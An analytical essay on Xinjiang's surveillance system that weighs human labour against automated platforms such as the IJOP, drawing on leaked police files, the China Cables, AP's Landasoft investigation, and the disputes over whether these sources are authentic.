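The political scientist Minxin Pei makes a similar case for China as a whole. Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2024) treats surveillance as above all labour-intensive, and argues that the party's control owes less to facial recognition and GPS tracking than to the people it organises (Pei, interviewed in Cheung 2024). In an interview with the China Media Project, Pei called grid management more labour-intensive than technology-driven, but also said that the most effective approach combines human intelligence with technology.

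Other writers put automation at the centre. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of AI in Chinese state surveillance, argues that "smart authoritarianism" extends control of society "beyond human abilities". Roth and Wang write of a "new totalitarianism" in Xinjiang, built on collecting and analysing personal information. They argue that computer programs determine whom the police arrest, while the officer entering the data can feel it is just routine work. A Uyghur who knew the system told Human Rights Watch that he once entered a friend's ID number and the app returned "immediate arrest".

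Byler makes the boldest claim of this kind in The China Project's *Xinjiang*, where he writes that the camp system uses "automated, real-time assessments" of huge amounts of data to sort people by their digital records and racial features. He calls the result an "automated crime against humanity" and wants moral judgment to extend to the software's designers. Yet in the same essay he mentions more than 60,000 low-level grid workers who scanned phones and faces and inspected homes. He had also complained in 2018 that reporting on surveillance technology was drawing attention away from the million civilians in Uyghur homes.

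The two sides differ mainly over whether the workforce used the software as a tool or was directed by it. Leibold sees officials as using technology to extend their reach. In Byler's later essay, the workers take direction partly from their superiors and partly from the platforms they use.

### Can labour and automation be ranked?

Technology may matter most because it multiplies what each official can do. If so, a large workforce is no evidence that technology was unimportant. Roth and Wang supply the main argument for this view. They point out that in an earlier age, security officials would have had to search such a mass of records by hand. Those officials could have followed selected individuals, but monitoring millions of people would have overwhelmed them.

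Between July 2016 and June 2017, the party commission that runs the IJOP flagged 1,869,310 people in Xinjiang for using Zapya, a file-sharing app. Officials going door to door could hardly have produced that list. Roth and Wang's own example, the electricity alert, is weaker because it may not have needed machine learning.

Spending doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the state invested in both. Xinjiang's investment in information technology and telecommunications, which includes ordinary commercial networks, doubled from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 10.1 billion in 2014, and the government planned 24 billion for 2017. Police hiring also peaked in 2017, the year the mass detentions began, so the timing doesn't show how many people the authorities would have detained with only the recruits or only the software.

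A cruder version of the surveillance system could have run without software, but not without people. Without the software, officials could still have visited homes, as they did in 2014, and scored residents on paper, as they did in Urumqi. They would have missed most of the Zapya users and found it much harder to recognise a suspect from another town. Without the people, the IJOP could still have issued alerts, but nobody would have searched the phones, questioned the families or taken anyone away.

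This supports Leibold's claim that the technology was not autonomous. It does not show that labour mattered more than technology to the scale of the repression, since the software may have let each officer investigate many more people. The same number of officers with only paper files might have detained far fewer.

The objection also doesn't establish how much freedom those officers had. One of the civil servants Byler heard about tried to apply the rules more flexibly to avoid hurting villagers' feelings, although he still had to assess them. A police officer who sees "immediate arrest" on a phone may not have that freedom. Each would count as one worker, so even a perfect count of Xinjiang's police could not show whether they were making decisions or following the app's instructions.

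## What have leaked files shown since the article appeared?

When Leibold's article appeared, outsiders could count the police jobs that Xinjiang advertised, but they couldn't see what an officer did after the IJOP flagged someone. Files leaked since then from party offices, police computers and a software company show some of what officers did.

### The China Cables

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables in November 2019. The leak consists of a manual for running the camps, four bulletins about the IJOP and a court document. Linguists and other experts checked the files. One of the experts, James Mulvenon of the intelligence contractor SOS International, found that they followed the templates for classified Chinese documents exactly.

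The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records that the IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. Local authorities sent 15,683 of them (64.2 percent) to re-education and criminally detained 706 (2.9 percent). They put 2,096 under "preventative surveillance" and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained".

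The bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared. The four outcomes cover 23,993 people, which leaves 419, or 1.7 percent, unexplained. Officials may also have cleared some of the 5,508, but the wording suggests that they saw detention as the normal result of an alert.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to re-education | Criminally detained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 (75%) | 542 (17%) |
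| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 (68%) | 0 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 (55%) | 79 (3%) |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 (28%) | 85 (3%) |

What happened to flagged people depended heavily on where they lived. Hotan criminally detained one in six, while Kashgar, with two-thirds of the names, reported no criminal detentions. The prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure is wrong, but an error of that size wouldn't change the pattern. Local leaders probably handled similar alerts differently, since the people flagged in each place are unlikely to have differed that much. That supports Leibold's claim that people made the decisions, although the people with discretion may have been prefecture leaders rather than front-line officers.

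The party did tell officials to check before acting. It wanted police, grassroots organisations, visiting teams and the ten-family groups to enter homes, ask questions and "investigate thoroughly". They had to find out whether a person had moved, died or gone abroad, and whether the phone and ID really belonged to that person. They then had to choose between criminal detention, re-education, interrogation and surveillance, depending on the number and seriousness of the tags the platform had attached to the person.

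Most of the specific checks would establish a person's identity and location, but not whether the suspicion was mistaken. With about 3,500 new names a day, officials had little time for further checks. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, added a handwritten note telling prefecture leaders to intensify the examinations.

The bulletin shows that people still decided what to do with the suspects the IJOP selected, so it doesn't fully support Mulvenon's claim to ICIJ that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. The party handled the list of nearly 1.9 million Zapya users in a similar way. It asked the ten-family groups to help investigate people the system had flagged for using the app, according to a later ASPI report's source notes, reproduced by China Digital Times.

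The camp manual is better evidence on coercion and inducement. It called for double-locked dormitory doors and a stay of at least a year. Staff scored detainees on "ideological transformation", study and discipline. The scores helped determine whether detainees could contact their families and when they could leave, so the inducements were things the state had taken from them.

### Two lists of detainees

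Two spreadsheets came to light in 2020. One of them, the Karakax List, records why officials interned 311 people from one county, an assessment of each family, and the reasoning about whether to release each person (Zenz 2022, *The Xinjiang Police Files*). Someone evidently weighed these cases individually, at least when deciding on release. The list has no date, signature or official stamp, so its credibility rests on its detailed contents.

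Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes how researchers tested the authenticity of the second leaked file, the Aksu List. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as immediate relatives. The researchers also compared nearly 200 ID numbers with an official court blacklist and found two matches, about the same rate as for the Karakax List. The recognised names are stronger evidence that the list is authentic than the two matches, which prove little.

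### The Urumqi police database

The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021) describes a much larger leak of 52 gigabytes of data, in close to 250 million rows, from the police in Urumqi. Landasoft, a private company, developed the reporting tool that produced the database. Several specialists commented on the files, but the story doesn't explain how The Intercept's reporters authenticated them. Zenz writes that it is unclear whether the anonymous source leaked or hacked the files.

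The weekly reports record ordinary police work in detail. In one week in April 2018, police in Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, searched the phones of 2,057 people with a device called the "anti-terrorism sword", which plugs into a phone, copies its contents and checks its files against a list of banned material. They also scanned 935 faces and sent in 237 intelligence reports, but found no suspects.

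The neighbourhood had 40 convenience police stations, so each searched about seven people a day with the device. That wasn't much work for a station with at least six staff, but the searches were enough to annoy residents. Police elsewhere in the city recorded complaints from people whom officers had checked three times in one night.

The database also fills a gap in the evidence on informants. Police recorded cash rewards for passing on information, and even for steps as small as linking a WeChat account to the reporting app. So many people sent in useless tips that police in one district issued a public reprimand. Residents had reported children urinating in a lift and small sums lost to online sellers of crabs and mooncakes. The reprimand listed ten kinds of tip to stop sending, including those unrelated to terrorism or policy on minorities.

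Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who lived in Kashgar, recalled that each group of ten families had to report someone every week, and that people made things up to avoid being sent to the camps themselves. His account supports Leibold's claim that coercion and inducement produced cooperation, but it also shows how both could make the resulting data less accurate.

On ethnic sorting, the database has a marker for finding Uyghurs that groups them with terrorists and former convicts, but no marker for Han Chinese. Police still investigated some Han, including Feng Siyu, an academic who had studied abroad and worked at Xinjiang University. She came to their attention over "foreign obscure software" on her phone. Police noted that the software had come with the phone and that she didn't use it, but she is believed to have been sentenced to two years in prison. Rune Steenberg, an anthropologist,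 thought that her travel, fluent Uyghur and work on Uyghur folklore had drawn suspicion.

These files show the IJOP issuing orders to police. One order required a police station to investigate a WeChat group offering free travel, partly because the group had over 200 "ethnic-language people", many of them relatives of prisoners. Police questioned a Uyghur man who had never heard of the group, and they wrote that they did not suspect him. They still confiscated his phone and had a local official monitor his household, apparently because of his sister's religious activities.

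In another case, police investigated and cleared a woman who sometimes talked on WeChat with a school friend at Stanford University. So officers could reject a suspicion, at least in Urumqi in 2018, after the first wave of detentions. But police didn't always leave people alone after clearing them.

One station received 40 IJOP notifications in 2018, and the number appeared to be growing. Byler, who reviewed the figures for The Intercept, thought the system was starting to direct police in new ways and that they now used AI "to a significant extent", especially to recognise faces. But recognising a face is a narrower task than judging whether a person is dangerous, so this use of AI is weaker evidence that machines were making the decisions.

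### Leibold returns to the subject

Yael Grauer, who had reported on the database for The Intercept, gave it to ASPI. Leibold and his co-authors used it in *The Architecture of Repression*, published in October 2021. According to Radio Free Asia, the British foreign ministry funded the publication.

The committee officials, police and visiting teams who met every day formed what the report calls a "Trinity". At their evening meetings they also decided whom to send for re-education, and the report calls the neighbourhood or village committee the "principal arbitrator" of the process. The authorities had noticed Anayit Abliz, the 18-year-old whose family received six visits in a week, because he used a file-sharing app. The Strategist explains that after they interned him, his neighbourhood committee "sentenced" him to three years.

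This is the strongest evidence for Leibold's original claim about who made the decisions, because it identifies who was present and what choice they faced. But the report gives technology a larger role at the start of the process. The party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission prompted millions of investigations by using the IJOP to send out "micro clues", such as an unexpected visitor or an overseas call. A committee might therefore decide what to do about a resident without having chosen to investigate that resident.

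In 2022, Roche and Leibold went further, writing that police used "new automated biometric surveillance" and that an AI system automatically flagged visitors and overseas calls. The ASPI report calls these kinds of alerts micro clues. A simple rule is enough to flag an overseas call, so calling the system AI doesn't show that it learned from data or judged character.

They kept the idea that the state treats Uyghurs differently, but explained it through "state racism" as well as ethnic sorting. The philosopher Michel Foucault used this term for the way a modern state divides its population into people whose lives it fosters and racial others whom it exposes to harm or death. They argue that all states do this to some degree. Police files from Urumqi can't test that claim, though they can show how officers treated Uyghurs.

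They also use political scientist Jennifer Pan's term "repressive assistance" for control presented as care. One police report described by The Intercept fits the term well. An older woman whose son was in detention grew close to an officer who visited her, treated him like a son and told him everything her son had done. The police presented her case as a success. Because the police wrote the report, we don't know whether she trusted the officer or feared him.

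### The Xinjiang Police Files

The next major leak came from the police computers of two counties, Konasheher in Kashgar prefecture and Tekes in the north-west. An anonymous hacker gave Zenz tens of thousands of files, which stop at the end of 2018. They include photographs of 2,884 people Zenz confirmed as detainees, and spreadsheets covering about 286,000 people, nearly everyone in Konasheher.

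Zenz calculated that between 12.3 and 12.7 percent of the county's non-Han adults were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2017 and 2018, over 64 times China's national imprisonment rate. Earlier estimates that the camps held more than a tenth of Uyghur adults had relied on much thinner evidence. But the new figure also includes people in prison and comes from one county, so it can't confirm those estimates for the whole region.

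To authenticate the files, Zenz checked that they were consistent with one another, compared ID numbers and camera data, and matched pictures of buildings with satellite images. Journalists from 13 media outlets did their own checks. Zenz acknowledges that someone could plant forgeries to discredit researchers, but argues that only the Chinese government could have produced so much material, including hundreds of portraits of police officers and a complete copy of a classified document that had only partly leaked before.

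The files also contain speeches by senior officials, including Chen Quanguo. Leaders demanded that guards treat detainees like dangerous criminals and readily open fire on anyone who tried to escape. The Xinjiang Papers, speeches and documents that appeared in 2019 and more fully in 2021, include an order from regional leaders to "round up all who should be rounded up". Zenz concludes from those papers that the central leadership ordered or clearly encouraged nearly every major policy in Xinjiang since 2016.

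These orders support the view that people were in charge, but those people were far removed from the suspects. A village official ordered to round up "all who should be rounded up" might still choose names, but had good reason not to leave any out. Zenz attributes the policy to "political paranoia", which is close to Leibold's account of leaders who grow more fearful as they add security measures. Zenz and Leibold have written together, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

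### Searches of 1.2 million phones

Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) examines the list of about 50,000 multimedia files that police used to find "violent and terrorist" material on phones. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Urumqi, a city of 3.5 million people, searched 1.2 million phones a total of nearly 11 million times. On average, that is about nine searches per phone and roughly 40,000 a day.

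China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation* quotes the finding that files on about 1,400 phones, roughly 0.12 percent of those searched, matched the list. Of the more than 1,000 different files that matched, 57 percent appeared to be common Islamic material, such as readings from the Quran. The low rate could mean that few people ever had such files, or that people had learned to delete them.

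In Radio Free Asia's *Rights group says Xinjiang phone search program targets Uyghurs* (2023), Maya Wang explains that two apps Urumqi residents had to install compared the files on their phones with the police list. This is the clearest case against the claim that people gathered much of the data, since officers with handheld devices could hardly have managed 40,000 searches a day alongside their other work. But the apps only looked for matches, and the important judgment, that a Quran recitation belonged on a list of terrorist material, came before any search began.

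### Inside the software company

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the foreign technology behind Chinese policing, based on over 20,000 internal emails and a large database from Landasoft. Kang (2025), in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, explains that reporters searched phone numbers in the material and compared the material with public records. Three outside experts vouched for a separate set of classified documents in the investigation, but that doesn't authenticate the emails.

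Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP and that the company had copied it from i2, an IBM program for analysing police data. Human Rights Watch had earlier named a CETC subsidiary as the IJOP's supplier. Both accounts can be right, since a system of that size may have had several suppliers.

AP also obtained a copy of the software and interviewed 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. The software combined police data into a dossier on each person and added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In principle, this is the division of labour Leibold describes.

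The interviews suggest that the decision often meant very little. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, recalled that officers were told "computers cannot lie" and that the people on the IJOP's lists were "absolutely correct". Parida Qabylqai, a Kazakh pharmacist, had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss at first assumed her listing was a mistake, but after finding her name in the IJOP, he told her she would end up in a camp, and she did.

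The surveillance systems made mistakes. Emails show Landasoft engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people the software had classed as high-risk could be released. A former police officer who checked people's ID cards found that cameras had often misidentified them. The bug could hardly have kept hundreds of people locked up if officials had routinely questioned the software's classifications.

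Six people told AP that officials in Xinjiang issued arrest quotas. Five were former officers and administrators, and the sixth was Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom the authorities put in charge of collecting information on her neighbours in Urumqi. Sidik watched a local official click a button marked "Push Alert" and fill a screen with the names of people to detain and interrogate. With a quota, leaders decide roughly how many people to arrest and the software helps supply the names, so a person can be arrested without the official or the program having identified them as dangerous.

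These accounts are the most serious challenge to Leibold's claim about who made the decisions. But they come from former officials, who have a reason to say that they only followed the computer. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant, did acknowledge his own part, though. He told AP that he went along with the arrest of a young police officer because he was too afraid to resist.

### Surveillance in 2026

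More recent evidence comes mainly from purchasing records. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses government and corporate records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in these regions and are acquiring biometric systems that use AI. They buy largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three biggest telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers despite American sanctions.

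Kondi describes a development from Maoist grassroots control to a high-tech system. The records are good evidence that the equipment has advanced, but camera contracts don't show whether the state now employs fewer people for surveillance.

### Denials and disputes

The Chinese government called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", and its embassy in London denied that such documents or orders existed. The Xinjiang government, replying to AP, defended surveillance technology as a means to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity". It added that it targets no ethnic group and that Western countries also use such technology.

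The last point is true, but it doesn't explain a database with a marker for Uyghurs. The denials also don't address the specific evidence, such as the relatives who recognised names on the Aksu List. Zenz also reports that in October 2019 Xinjiang's authorities ordered a clean-up of local data, especially records of people's "detention status". The order suggests that such records existed, although ordinary concern for data security could partly explain why it was given.

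Much of the dispute concerns Zenz himself. The Chinese government sanctioned him in March 2021, and critics cite his employer, the anti-communist Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, as a reason to doubt his work. His own table lists eight publications of internal or semi-public material, and he was a publisher of six. A biased researcher could choose misleading extracts or miscalculate rates, but Zenz put many of the original files online, where others can check them. The Urumqi database reached the public through The Intercept.

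The leaks are not fully independent of one another. The Intercept, *The Architecture of Repression* and Roche and Leibold all used the Urumqi files, and FairPlanet's *China continues crackdown on Uyghurs with phone surveillance* traces the 2023 phone study to the same 52-gigabyte database. Grauer also obtained the Landasoft emails, so that leak may share a source with the others.

The files are patchy. Some come from Urumqi, a mostly Han city, and others from Konasheher, a largely Uyghur county, while the IJOP bulletin covers one week at the height of the detentions. An officer in Urumqi in 2018 might have had time to clear someone whom an officer in Kashgar would have sent to a camp the year before. All the police files predate Chen Quanguo's departure in 2021, and nothing comparable has come out to show how officials have handled alerts since then.
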